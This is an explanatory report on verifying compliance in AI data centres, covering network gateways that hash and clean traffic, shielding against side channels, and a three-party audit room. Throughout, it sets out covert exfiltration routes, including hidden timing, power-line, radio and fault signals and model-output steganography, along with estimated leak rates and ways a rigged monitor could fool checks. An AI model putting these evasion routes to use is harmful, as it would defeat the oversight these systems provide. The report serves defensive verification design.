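Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway, the Secure Gateway Device, to sit on that cable. It hashes the contents of all traffic entering or leaving the data centre and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data for later challenges. This is meant to stop the prover from sending out the results of undeclared work through the cable. The gateway does not detect work whose results never leave the cluster.

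The gateway also works as an active warden, a device that rewrites and re-times traffic to remove hidden messages. Copying and hashing the traffic, as the network taps described by Baker and colleagues would do, is not enough. A hash covers the data in a packet, the small unit in which networks send data, but not the time the packet left, so it would miss a message hidden in the timing. Engineers have built active wardens before, but for a single owner who trusted the device, whereas two rivals have to rely on this one.

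The outer connection is a good place for such a device because it carries little data. A worst-case estimate by Cankaya and colleagues assumes that 100,000 accelerators each generate 2,000 tokens a second for customers (a token is a word or part of a word), and that each token takes up about 200 bytes once formatted. The whole cluster then sends out 40 gigabytes a second. A single H100 can exchange data with neighbouring chips at more than twenty times that rate.

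### The path of one packet

A customer's question to an AI model crosses the internet encrypted, and a server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The question then passes through the gateway before it reaches the internal network that leads to the accelerators.

A packet has a header, which contains addresses and other details for the network, and a payload, which here is the text of the question. Some header fields have no single correct value. For example, the sender's computer picks a port number to identify the connection and a starting number for counting the bytes it sends. A sender can hide a message in these values, so the warden overwrites them.

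The warden writes zeros in fields where a constant would do no harm, such as padding. It gives starting sequence numbers random values, because an attacker who could predict them might hijack the connection. If it changes a starting number, it must shift the sequence number in every later packet of the connection by the same amount. It also keeps a table of the original and new values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that it can translate replies.

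The warden then buffers the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between packets no longer depend on the sender. Retransmitting the packet also removes any signal hidden in the physical properties of the light.

A hash processor fingerprints the payload but not the header, so the hashing can come before or after the rewriting. Each hash is 32 bytes long and can cover many packets. It travels to the verifier along a separate fibre, and both sides can record when it arrives. The cleaned packet goes on to the accelerators, and the model's answer later returns by the same route.

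This description assumes that traffic inside the data centre is unencrypted, which is not unusual. If it is encrypted, the gateway hashes the encrypted payload and still cleans the readable headers. The prover stores the keys with its records so the closed facility can decrypt the traffic after the sessions end. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys by the same joint method as the random header values, to stop the prover from hiding messages in its choice of keys. But the verifier's random-number device would then also have the keys, so the prover would have to be certain that the device had no other link to the outside.

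Encryption could also bring the gateway into conflict with the security measures AI companies want. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that his team found possible difficulties with the SL5 requirements on encrypted network traffic and discussed ways around them.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

The prover and verifier generate the random header values together, using a coin-flip protocol, because either side could hide messages in values it chose alone. The prover could signal to an accomplice outside, and the verifier could smuggle out the prover's secrets.

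Each side supplies its own random-number device. Each device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. The devices reveal their numbers only after both commitments have arrived, and each checks the other's number against its commitment. They then combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the prover's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1011, the result is 1101.

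Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before learning the other's. If at least one of the numbers is random and secret until the reveal, the result is random too. A side that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice.

The devices prepare long lists of these values in advance, so that no packet has to wait for a coin flip. The warden must use the values in order, so each device knows which value comes next and can compare it with a copy of the traffic leaving the warden. This check exposes a wrong value but does not stop the packet that carries it, so it works only as a deterrent. It might not deter a prover that cared about only one short message.

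### How a splitter replaces a trusted chip

Passive splitters make the copies by sending the same light down two fibres. In one common type, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres together and stretches them until light passes from one into the other. This type contains no electronics that anyone could reprogram. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents one monitoring side from interfering with the other's copy.

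The hash processor is the hardest part to make acceptable to both sides. It belongs to the verifier, who depends on it for correct hashes, but it can read every unencrypted question and answer that passes through the gateway. It can send data out only through the fibre that carries the hashes, and a splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal. The prover compares each hash with one it computes from its own copy of the data.

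Even correct hashes could carry a message in their timing or in the properties of the light. The prover therefore adds its own device, the timing warden, which receives the hashes and sends them on at regular intervals. The timing warden could alter the hashes, so a splitter after it lets the verifier's hash processor confirm that the same hashes came out.

Splitters let each side read its own copy of the light with its own equipment, so neither has to trust the other's signal processor to turn the light into bits.

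The parties still share the splitters and the fibre layout, and both must be sure that no extra fibre leaves the box. The splitters and layout are much easier to examine than a processor. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests the same approach for taps in general, so that the prover can watch everything a tap sends out.

### What the verifier can demand later

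The prover has to be able to find the data behind any hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 one-token packets, and the model answers two questions with 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. The prover records which parts of the answers each hash covers. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover sends both questions and the matching parts of the answers to the closed facility, which recreates the 150 packets and compares the hashes.

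Covering more packets with each hash reduces the storage the verifier needs but increases the work the facility must repeat to answer a challenge. With one hash per packet, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes a year for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. One hash per 100 packets would cut that to about 2 petabytes. A single hash for a month of traffic would take up almost no space, but the facility would have to repeat a month of work to check it.

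Under the sampling formula, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a misreporting rate of 0.1%. At 100 packets per hash, the cluster produces two million hashes a second, so it would generate 3,200 in under two milliseconds. Those hashes cover 320,000 tokens, which one accelerator could produce in under three minutes. Replaying them would take somewhat longer, because the model has to process the questions first.

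If 0.1% of records were false, they would still represent the output of 100 accelerators. If the false records matched the output of only one accelerator, 3,200 challenges would have a 3% chance of finding any. The verifier would need about 300,000 challenges for a 95% chance, but one accelerator would need only about four hours to process the tokens involved. Computing power therefore does not limit how closely the verifier can check for persistent cheating. However, sampling is unlikely to catch a single false record among the billions that the cluster produces each day, which matters if a violator needs to send only a short message.

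The prover also has to worry that the verifier might guess the data behind a hash. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in a month a single specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or covering more packets with each hash. At 100 packets per hash the problem disappears. Today's formats also include details that are hard to guess, such as timestamps, but future formats may leave them out.

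The hard drives needed to store a year of outgoing traffic would cost the prover less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. The traffic would come to about 1,260 petabytes, which would fill 45,000 drives of 28 terabytes, at a cost of 22.5 million euros at early 2026 prices. This figure covers only the drives, but Cankaya and colleagues chose a very wasteful format, and better data management could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. The company would also have to protect a year of customers' conversations from thieves, which it might find harder to accept than the cost.

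### What could still leak out

Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from escaping is probably futile. They estimate how much data could still get out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity.

The model's own answers are by far the largest leak. A model usually picks each token partly at random, which gives the prover some freedom over the text. An agreed seed for the random choices removes most of this freedom, because the closed facility can repeat the computation and should get the same token. But accelerators round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Even when the prover is honest, the replay therefore sometimes differs slightly from the original, and the facility has to tolerate this.

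Rinberg and others measured in 2025 how much information could hide within this tolerance. For one open model, Qwen3-30B, it was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues round this to 0.1 bit. At 2,000 tokens a second, 200,000 GPUs would leak:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At 40 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the prover manipulates every answer and the cluster does nothing but produce answers. If the prover used only 1% of the output, the transfer would take about 230 days. The estimate also applies a measurement from one fairly small model to every model in the cluster. But many valuable results are far smaller than a terabyte, and at the full rate a gigabyte would take less than four minutes.

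One remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so that the facility need not tolerate any difference. Inference (running a finished model) already gives identical results on many systems if the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stay the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software in April 2026 that it says keeps results identical with little loss of speed, even when the batch size changes. The prover would have to record details such as the batches and software versions, and the facility would need either identical hardware or software that imitates it exactly. Cankaya and colleagues propose controlling that hardware with network taps too, so that the verifier would not have to trust it.

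The other remedy is to add a little noise to the model's scores for possible next tokens, just enough to mask the rounding differences. For each token, the cluster would send about 50 scores to a warden, which would return its choice of token. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. But the warden would help choose every word customers receive, a much bigger role than cleaning packet headers. Exact repeatability looks like the better goal, because it keeps the gateway simple and AI companies have their own reasons to want it.

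Faked hardware failures would leak far less. The prover controls when a response breaks off, and outsiders can't easily tell a staged breakdown from a real one. Meta's experience training Llama 3 suggests about 96 real failures a day in a cluster of this size. If the prover staged failures at that rate, it could send out about 1 kilobit a day, roughly the length of a text message. The verifier could look for suspicious failure rates in the data that the gateway has already hashed. The warden could also add false failures, which outsiders could not tell from the cluster's. The estimate is rough because it relies on failures during training, and Cankaya and colleagues found no comparable figures for GPUs that serve customers.

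The fixed release schedule limits the prover's ability to send messages through the timing of packets, but leaves it some freedom to vary their order and number. The warden can remove most of this freedom by sending a set number of packets for each connection in each time window, in an order it chooses. The prover could then send messages only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this method to carry much less information but give no figure.

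Some data, such as a GPU's reported temperature or fan speed, cannot be verified because nobody can recompute them later. The rules would have to limit how much of this data may leave, and the verifier could check that limit from the hashed records. The design does not restrict messages hidden in traffic entering the data centre. Customers can type whatever they like, and rewriting their questions might make the answers worse.

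### Tests so far

Cankaya and colleagues published the design in April 2026. By the conference that summer, they had a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. The worst-case traffic of a 100,000-accelerator cluster is about 8,000 times greater. Speed is probably not a serious obstacle, though, since others have already built most of the parts.

| Part | Evidence that it can work | What the evidence leaves open |
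|---|---|---|
| Header rewriting | A research warden made from network switches ran at 100 gigabits a second and tracked 200,000 connections | The warden had one owner, who trusted it |
| Hashing | By calculation, 12 circuits on an FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second, using 13% of the chip | Nobody has run them as part of a gateway |
| Recording traffic | The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA taps to timestamp trades | The adversaries are traders, not states |
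| Software processing | One ordinary server in Google's network handled 37 gigabits a second | Google controls both the server and the network |

The stock exchange is the closest precedent, because some traders try to hide what they do and regulators require complete records that hold up in a legal dispute. But the exchange operates its own taps, and traders can't inspect them for leaks. The combination of splitters, coin flips and mutual checks has no comparable track record. Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs to be tested on hardware and attacked by specialists in network and physical security. A first demonstration would need only one server running a model, an FPGA-based gateway and a second server for checking.

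Others have begun to build simpler taps. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), Ulyssean built a prototype with physical taps in 2025, and Amodo Design, a British engineering company, built one in 2026. Amodo also used network cards with their own processors to test limits on how much data may pass between server trays.

Enforcing a limit of this kind requires measuring only how much data passes, not its content. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two GPUs each. Training a model across both servers produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between them, while answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. A training method designed to communicate less cut the total traffic by a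 factor of about 100, but its bursts still far exceeded the limit.

The experiment suggests a cheap addition to a gateway, though it used four GPUs, which are a poor model of a cluster with thousands. The monitoring software also ran on the prover's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A separate device such as Amodo's would remove that weakness. A limit could not distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one if both were only answering questions. To tell them apart, the verifier needs the content that a tap records.

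Amodo is also working on the step after the tap. In August 2026 tomsmilton, who runs the company, wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that it had built a research cluster in the north of England and was building a pilot system in Sheffield to verify inference. He proposed that Britain's AI Security Institute review the pilot and try to defeat it, so government testing was still only a suggestion. He estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on such technology and that total spending had been less than £15 million. These are his company's estimates, and he was arguing for public money for his own field.

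Amodo has also published a progress report on the components this approach needs, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* relays some of the grades. The algorithms have advanced well, but Amodo gave a grade of "not on track" to assurance that taps are correctly installed, physical security, and the security of the servers that repeat the work. Attempts to defeat the recomputation had not started. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, adds that wardens against side channels received the same grade. That account is less reliable, since it lists 18 grades for what it describes as 17 tasks.

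Low grades help Amodo's case for more funding, but they are consistent with the call by Cankaya and colleagues for hardware tests and attacks by specialists. Cankaya's later draft of a complete system still makes network taps the default way of collecting evidence, so the plan depends on getting them right.

Correct installation also means that no data can bypass the tap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a state might smuggle data out, perhaps with hardware hidden inside the servers, even if inspectors had tapped every optical cable. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the data centre, and leave ensuring this to whoever guards the building.

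## Shielding a cluster so that the gateway cannot be bypassed

MIRI's warning that data could bypass a tapped cable comes from a survey its Technical Governance Team published in May 2026. The survey also proposes equipment that inspectors could add to an existing data centre to close the other routes. In its main example, the equipment surrounds each group of eight NVIDIA racks (576 accelerators in total). Monitored optical cables would be the only intended way for data to enter or leave the group.

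MIRI assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, so its proposal is meant to limit leaks from each group to a few thousand bits a second rather than stop them all. That is about 1/20,000 the speed of a 100-megabit home internet connection.

The survey covers several kinds of channel. Radio waves can carry data through air and walls, and in one experiment an ordinary computer's memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete. Ultrasound travels through air, metal, floors and the water in cooling pipes. Power cables can carry a signal on top of the current, and cooling water can also carry an electrical signal. A hidden optical fibre can be thinner than a millimetre, and a declared fibre can carry extra light that a tap doesn't record. Somebody could also walk out with a flash drive. Magnetic fields and heat can pass through shielding, but they change too slowly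 to carry much data. MIRI thinks a verifier can cover every possible channel, but acknowledges this is a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it.

### How noise limits a hidden channel

The Shannon-Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

*C* is the rate in bits per second and *B* is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range the sender uses, in hertz. *S* and *N* are the power of the signal and of the noise at the receiver. No encoding method can beat this limit, so the verifier doesn't have to guess which one the prover would use. The verifier only has to make the signal very weak compared with the noise.

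Engineers usually give the ratio S/N in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. At −20 dB, the signal has a hundredth of the power of the noise.

Suppose the verifier wants to cap a channel at 1% of its bandwidth, which means 0.01 bits a second for each hertz. Then log₂(1 + S/N) must be at most 0.01, so:

S/N = 2^0.01 − 1 ≈ 0.007, or about −22 dB.

The noise must be about 140 times as strong as the signal. On a channel 1 gigahertz wide, however, 1% still allows 10 million bits a second. To hold that channel to 1 kilobit a second, the verifier has to cap it at a millionth of its bandwidth:

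S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007, or about −62 dB.

The noise must now be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

When the signal is this weak, the sender gains almost nothing by using a wider band, because the extra bandwidth brings in more noise. But the verifier's noise has to cover every frequency the prover's hardware might use, because one quiet band would be enough for a leak.

### Walls, jammers and listening devices

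The verifier can weaken the signal with metal walls. At the frequency used in the concrete-wall experiment, a millimetre of steel absorbs nearly all of the signal, so the weak points are the doors and the openings for air, water and cables. MIRI suggests routing these openings through channels with at least two right-angled bends and putting metal sheets between the racks.

The verifier can also raise the noise by aiming jammers at the racks. The radio noise they transmit has to be unpredictable, or the prover's receiver could subtract it.

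Jamming can reduce the amount of shielding needed. In the gigahertz case, 62 dB of shielding would be needed if a hidden transmitter were as powerful as the jammer, but 42 dB would be enough if the jammer were 100 times as powerful as the transmitter. This works if the jamming reaches the receiver at full strength, as it would if the receiver were in a neighbouring group with its own jammer. If the receiver were outside all the enclosures, the wall would weaken the signal and the jamming equally, so it would help only by pushing the signal below the natural background noise.

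Antennas inside the enclosure monitor for signals that should not be there. The jammer would drown these out too, so MIRI borrows a technique from electronic warfare called look-through. The jammer can pause for brief, unpredictable moments while the antennas check for signals. Alternatively, it can run continuously while the sensor subtracts a copy of the jamming noise. An experiment with ordinary radios reduced the noise by 39 dB this way.

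Sensors of this kind catch fast leaks more easily than slow ones. If the sensor and the prover's receiver pick up the hidden signal equally well, a signal 22 dB below the noise at the receiver would be 17 dB above the noise left after subtraction, and the sensor would easily detect it. A signal at −62 dB would be 23 dB below the remaining noise, so the sensor could find it only by averaging over a long time, if at all.

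Other routes need different barriers:

| Route | Proposed defence | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power cables | Filters that block high frequencies, plus added noise | Filters must let low frequencies through |
| Sound through racks and floor | Air gaps and vibration-damping supports | Cooling pipes still connect the racks |
| Cooling water | A transparent tank in which the water falls through air, with electrical grounding | The operator has to alter the cooling system |
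| Extra light in declared fibres | Verifier's equipment that turns light into electrical signals and back | Training may need hundreds of converters per group |
| Holes drilled from a tunnel | Tempered glass under each rack, which shatters when drilled | Inspectors must check the glass |

Power cables show why one defence is rarely enough. Commercial filters built to government security standards typically let through signals in the kilohertz range. With 10 kilohertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, one cable could carry 10,000 bits a second, and the 64 cables serving a group could carry 640,000. MIRI expects that adding noise to the cables and monitoring them continuously would cut this to tens of bits a second per cable. At 30 bits a second each, the 64 cables would still carry about 2,000 bits a second, which is much of the allowance for the whole group.

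Unannounced inspections are meant to find the hidden hardware. Inspectors can test an enclosure quickly by running a jammer inside and measuring how much of the signal escapes. They can also open servers, compare X-rays of components with a known-good example, or take equipment away and dismantle it. MIRI is unsure whether an inspector or a state hiding a device would have the advantage at this last stage. The expectation that inspectors would find enough to deter cheating is based on intuition.

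### How much leakage is tolerable

A few kilobits a second are of little use for moving a large model. Sending a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, or 560 billion bits, would take about three and a half years at 5 kilobits a second. Thiergart and colleagues use the same reasoning in the SL5 draft, where a hardware limit on outgoing data makes stealing a model impractically slow.

The same limit of 5 kilobits a second would stop a prover from secretly linking groups of racks for ordinary training. Even the low-communication training method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested would need about 30,000 times that bandwidth.

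But this limit applies to each group of racks. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 174 groups, and if each leaked 5 kilobits a second, together they could send out the 70-billion-weight model in about a week. The prover would have to hide a transmitter in every group, which would greatly increase the risk of discovery. Still, an agreement should set a limit for the whole building as well as for each group.

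Small results are harder to contain. At about 17 bits per token, 5 kilobits a second would carry nearly 300 tokens a second, or 25 million a day, so a 1,000-token answer would get out in under four seconds. This matters most if a treaty forbids certain uses of an approved model. Cankaya considers such use the most challenging violation to detect. The prover wouldn't need to connect several groups, because a single modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest models.

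Cankaya and colleagues describe channels with very low bandwidth as "inherently offense-dominant", meaning that the attacker has the advantage. They think the remaining danger is that someone runs hidden computation inside the cluster and sends out the result in a very small signal. Shielding can't detect the computation, so they recommend taps on the internal network and checks on how much of the accelerators' capacity the declared work accounts for.

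Periodic memory wipes could also help. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces, to check that nothing else is left. A prover running a secret training job would have to smuggle out its progress before each wipe or lose it, and sending one terabyte at 5 kilobits a second would take about 50 years. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group's main memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its built-in drives would take hours. Wipes would do little against a short forbidden task that finished before the next wipe.

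The prover can tolerate far less leakage to the verifier. At 5 kilobits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second. Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter in the closed facility where the verifier's computers examine the prover's data. That facility might occupy only three racks, so the parties could guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

### What the shielding would cost

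MIRI estimates that the materials would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the equipment inside, assuming $4 million per rack. The steel for the walls would cost less than $450 before fabrication. Power filters would probably be the largest expense, perhaps along with the jamming and listening electronics.

Materials for the 174 groups in the larger cluster would cost between $6 million and $26 million. This is much more than the taps at the edge of the data centre, which Cankaya estimated at under 0.01% of the data centre's cost, but small compared with the racks, which cost more than $5 billion.

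The estimate leaves out guards and inspections. Dismantling ten racks and not returning them to service would cost about 40 million dollars, more than all the shielding materials. Inspectors could save money by taking only the parts most likely to hide a device.

The figures for materials are also uncertain. They come from a three-week survey of published research, and MIRI labels them as work in progress. They are based on the assumption that filters will be mass-produced for AI clusters around the world, but manufacturers now make filters of this quality in small numbers and largely by hand. MIRI calculated the low end of the range by adding up the cost of a filter's main components and doubling it to cover assembly and testing.

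The cost also depends on what the cluster does. A group that only answers customers' questions needs just a few monitored links if it handles each question from start to finish, but operators often split this work between groups, which then exchange large amounts of data. For training, the equipment to convert the light in every fibre could cost several per cent as much as the servers, far more than the rest of the shielding.

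### Doubts about the proposal

Nobody has yet shown that the complete design works. Cankaya, who carried out the survey, later listed open problems: cheap power filters that can be mass-produced, tamper-evident enclosures that are quick to produce, and a hardware test of look-through jamming. He also wants specialists to try running a secret workload on monitored hardware and getting the results out. These attempts would reveal more about the design than further calculations of signal strength.

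Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious about adding protection late. Their SL5 draft, published two months before the survey, concentrates on measures that "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". They call for shielded racks, rooms with radio shielding, and dedicated power conditioning. The two positions differ partly because Thiergart and colleagues want to keep an owner's secrets from an intruder who may not care about being caught, while MIRI tolerates some leakage and relies on the prover's fear of discovery. Even so, government experience with shielded rooms gives little reason to expect a quick installation to work on the first attempt.

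The SL5 ban on wireless devices and microphones would also rule out much of the verifier's equipment, since the jammers transmit radio signals and the acoustic sensors are a kind of microphone. An owner would worry that a sensitive antenna beside its servers might pick up its secrets. Cankaya therefore wants the sensors to send the verifier only an alarm.

MIRI also suggests keeping the full sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that the prover can't know how weak a signal must be to escape notice. This could be an effective deterrent, but it is hard to reconcile with joint construction. Cankaya wants both sides to check that the sensors behave as specified, and the prover can hardly do that if the verifier withholds part of the specification.

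Cankaya points out that the prover could rehearse on a replica of the shielding, as it could with sealed enclosures. It would still have to get past every layer in the real building, including any sensor whose sensitivity it had misjudged. But rehearsal weakens the argument that each attempt to cheat carries a new risk.

False alarms, already a worry for the hash checks, may be the larger practical problem here. A faulty power supply or a loose panel could trigger one. If each of the 174 groups had one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to investigate one about every two days. Each alarm should lead to a search, because a hidden transmitter found on site is much harder to explain away than a burst of radio noise.

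If governments needed the shielding quickly, MIRI would start by blocking radio emissions from ordinary components and signals in power lines, because these channels can carry a lot of data without any hidden hardware. Inspectors could add the other defences as manufacturers produced them. Until those were in place, the shielding would protect much less against a state that had already hidden devices in the servers.

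## An audit room that runs on three parties' computers

The hashes that a gateway records are useful evidence only if someone examines the data behind a few of them. That data includes customers' conversations, and replaying it also requires the prover's model, so at this stage the verifier's equipment comes closest to the prover's secrets. Cankaya proposes doing this work in an auditing environment, a small guarded facility inside the prover's building. Confidential data would never leave the building, even encrypted.

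The facility can be small because the verifier challenges only a random sample of records, and it can be slow because no customer is waiting for the results. But its computers must rebuild files from packets, rerun AI models and check whether the results break a rule. Cankaya deliberately puts the complicated work in this room, which gives it a larger attack surface than any other part of the system.

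### One challenge from start to finish

The verifier may want to check an answer that a model gave to a customer. The device that hashed the traffic ignored file boundaries, so the verifier can't tell from a hash whether it covers a conversation, a file download or parts of both. The prover can publish a manifest, which lists, for example, the run of hashes that belongs to one answer. The verifier uses the manifest only to choose what to check and doesn't have to trust it, because the computers in the room can compare it with the data. The prover also keeps a private manifest with the details needed for a replay.

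The verifier sends the chosen hashes into the room through a data diode. The sending device has a laser but no light sensor, the receiving device has a sensor but no laser, and an optical isolator sits between them. The prover also puts splitters on the fibre to check for any signal travelling out of the room.

The prover then supplies the plaintext (the original data behind the hashes), the relevant entries from its private manifest, and the recorded settings needed for an exact replay, such as the accelerator type and software versions.

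Three separate groups of computers receive identical copies of the data. Each group hashes its copy to confirm that it matches the earlier commitments, reassembles the question and answer, and checks them against the manifest. The group then reruns the model to see whether the model gives the recorded answer, which works only if the rerun reproduces the original rounding.

A matching replay shows that the declared model produced the answer, but not that the rules allowed this use. Each group therefore runs screening software that checks whether the model is on an approved list and whether the conversation suggests a forbidden purpose.

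The groups compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Like the green light on a warhead detector, the result contains much less information than the evidence behind it. If the groups find no problem, it can repeat the challenged hashes, which the verifier already has. If they find a violation, it can list the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

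A prover that can't produce data matching the hash fails the challenge immediately. If the replay gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the settings or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three groups disagree, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation. Cankaya doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, because he considers that partly a political question.

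### What the third party adds

A trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Cankaya wants at least three of them in the audit room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each is a small cluster with its own hardware, software and supply chain, air-gapped from everything except the monitored fibres.

The verifier relies on its own cluster to prevent a false acquittal, and the prover relies on its own to prevent a false accusation. Two clusters would be enough for this, but if they disagreed, their results wouldn't show which one was wrong. A third result makes it easier to identify which cluster is probably wrong. All the clusters must agree before anything leaves the room, so two matching results can't override the third.

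The third party's computers also handle the confidential data, so the prover has to guard against another government as well as its rival.

Like the paired hashing chips, the three clusters should share as little design as possible. But they have to produce identical outputs, which is easier when the output is only a short verdict. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers that compare their results. Those systems mostly guard against accidental faults, whereas a state could prepare attacks on several different computers at once.

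### A small instructor and a fast executor

Each party needs powerful accelerators to rerun a large model, but few countries can make their own. Cankaya proposes splitting each cluster into two parts. A fast commercial machine called the executor does the heavy computing, while a small, simple device called the instructor makes the decisions that affect security and is the only part the party has to trust.

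The instructor sends the executor the inputs to the computation but not the prover's claimed result, then compares the executor's result with the claim. If a rigged executor had the claim, it could return a copy without doing any computation. The verifier's executor could easily be rigged this way if it came from a company in the prover's country. Without the claim, a rigged executor can pass only by doing the computation correctly or by guessing the result.

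A replay can run faster if the executor receives the whole conversation at once, including the answer, rather than generating the answer one token at a time. The instructor then can't withhold the answer as the hidden claim, so in Cankaya's example it withholds a table of intermediate numbers from inside the model. The prover would have to record a compressed version of such numbers during the original run, which adds to its work.

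The prover could still try to hide the expected numbers in the material it supplies for the replay, where a rigged executor could find them. The inputs from the network must match the earlier hashes, but the prover declares some of the settings itself, so the parties should keep the list of settings short and its format fixed.

An instructor that only compares bits, reads file headers and checks signatures could be simple enough for formal verification. TrustGuard, a research design, gives a rough idea of how much code it might need. TrustGuard's sentry, a small device that checks a processor's work and holds back the output until the check is complete, took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. The designers tested it in simulation and built an FPGA prototype. But TrustGuard relies on one sentry that everybody trusts, and it checks an ordinary processor, not a cluster running a large AI model.

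### Keeping the prover's secrets in the room

The prover has to assume that the verifier's cluster is hostile, so it uses the same defences as at the gateway. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the cluster sends out, and the prover's own equipment retransmits each verdict as a new light signal, in batches or at random times. The verifier's cluster can check that the verdict hasn't changed on the way.

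These defences don't protect against a dishonest screening program. If the verifier wrote a program that hid secret information in its verdicts, all three clusters would run it correctly and agree on the result. Cankaya suggests that the instructor could check that both the prover and the verifier have signed a program before using it. The prover could then veto new software. Cankaya wants to re-examine old records with better programs, so that cheats have to worry about future detection methods, but a guilty prover could refuse to sign those programs. The agreement would need a deadline for raising objections and a way to settle them.

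MIRI would tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits a second from a group of racks in the main cluster, but that would be far too much in the audit room. The verifier's programmable computers there work directly on weights, customers' data and training data, so they can search all of it for the most valuable fact and send out only that. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether the prover has trained a model on a particular set of documents, takes one bit.

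### A budget for faults

None of these defences stops leaks through deliberate faults, which are as much a danger here as with paired hashing chips. A rigged computer can give a wrong verdict only when a secret bit is one, so the verifier learns that a bit is one each time an answer is missing. Cankaya cites work by Yen and Joye on this kind of leak and again proposes an agreed budget for faults.

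The budget has to take account of the number of challenges as well as the number of faults. Suppose the room handles 3,200 challenges a day and a rigged computer spoils at most one of them. It has 3,201 options, because it can spoil any of the 3,200 or none, so its choice can convey:

log₂ 3,201 ≈ 11.6 bits a day.

At that rate a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 22 days, with no more than one fault a day. If the room released a single verdict for each day's batch, the presence or absence of a fault could convey only one bit a day. Leaking the key would then take 256 days and about 128 faults, which should exceed any sensible fault budget. But one accidental malfunction would delay the results for the whole batch.

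The parties must also decide how many audit rooms to build. With one in every data centre, secrets never have to leave the site, but each room is another place where they might leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the prover would need a secure way to move its data to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, extends the sharing to a single data centre that both sides have verified for private computations, alongside special-purpose verification devices in many data centres. It estimates that verifying compliance with rules on AI work in data centres could become possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

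Cankaya also lists as open questions how to install each party's computers securely, how to power them, and which device should produce the signal that feeds data to all three. Once audits begin, the verifier's computers will have held the prover's secrets, so the prover can't safely let them leave the building intact, even if the verifier wants to take them apart to look for tampering.

### Doing it with fewer computers

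Some designs need less equipment. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes two in which only one side reruns the computation. The prover can do so inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, in which case the verifier must make sure that the prover's machine can't fetch the right answer from outside. Or the verifier can do so inside an enclosure that the prover controls, in which case the prover must make sure that the verifier's machine can't send anything out. One machine costs less than three, but the other side has no second result to check the first against, so the audit relies more on the enclosure being secure.

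Confidential computing would replace much of the audit room with security features inside the chip. The chip would sign a report naming the audit program that ran. Gloria Z notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already offer private AI services built this way, and that a customer's app checks the report much as an auditor would. The computing overhead is modest, since Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate for encryption on an H100 was 11% of its capacity.

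Gloria Z points out that leading models are too large for one protected environment, and that auditors would need to examine a company's software without learning its proprietary techniques. Companies selling private AI have to solve both problems anyway, but even with both solved, a rival state would still have to trust the chip vendor.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol that Cankaya discusses, an AI model reads private files and may answer questions about them only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer can therefore carry at most two bits, although 3,200 answers could still carry 6,400 bits. The protocol relies on confidential computing, but Cankaya thinks its software could also run in his audit room.

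### Proofs that need no room

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that a computation gave the recorded result without handing over the model or the data. The verifier's equipment would never process the prover's plaintext, so the parties would not need the three clusters or most of the protection around them. Cankaya treats this as his second option, to adopt if the technique matures.

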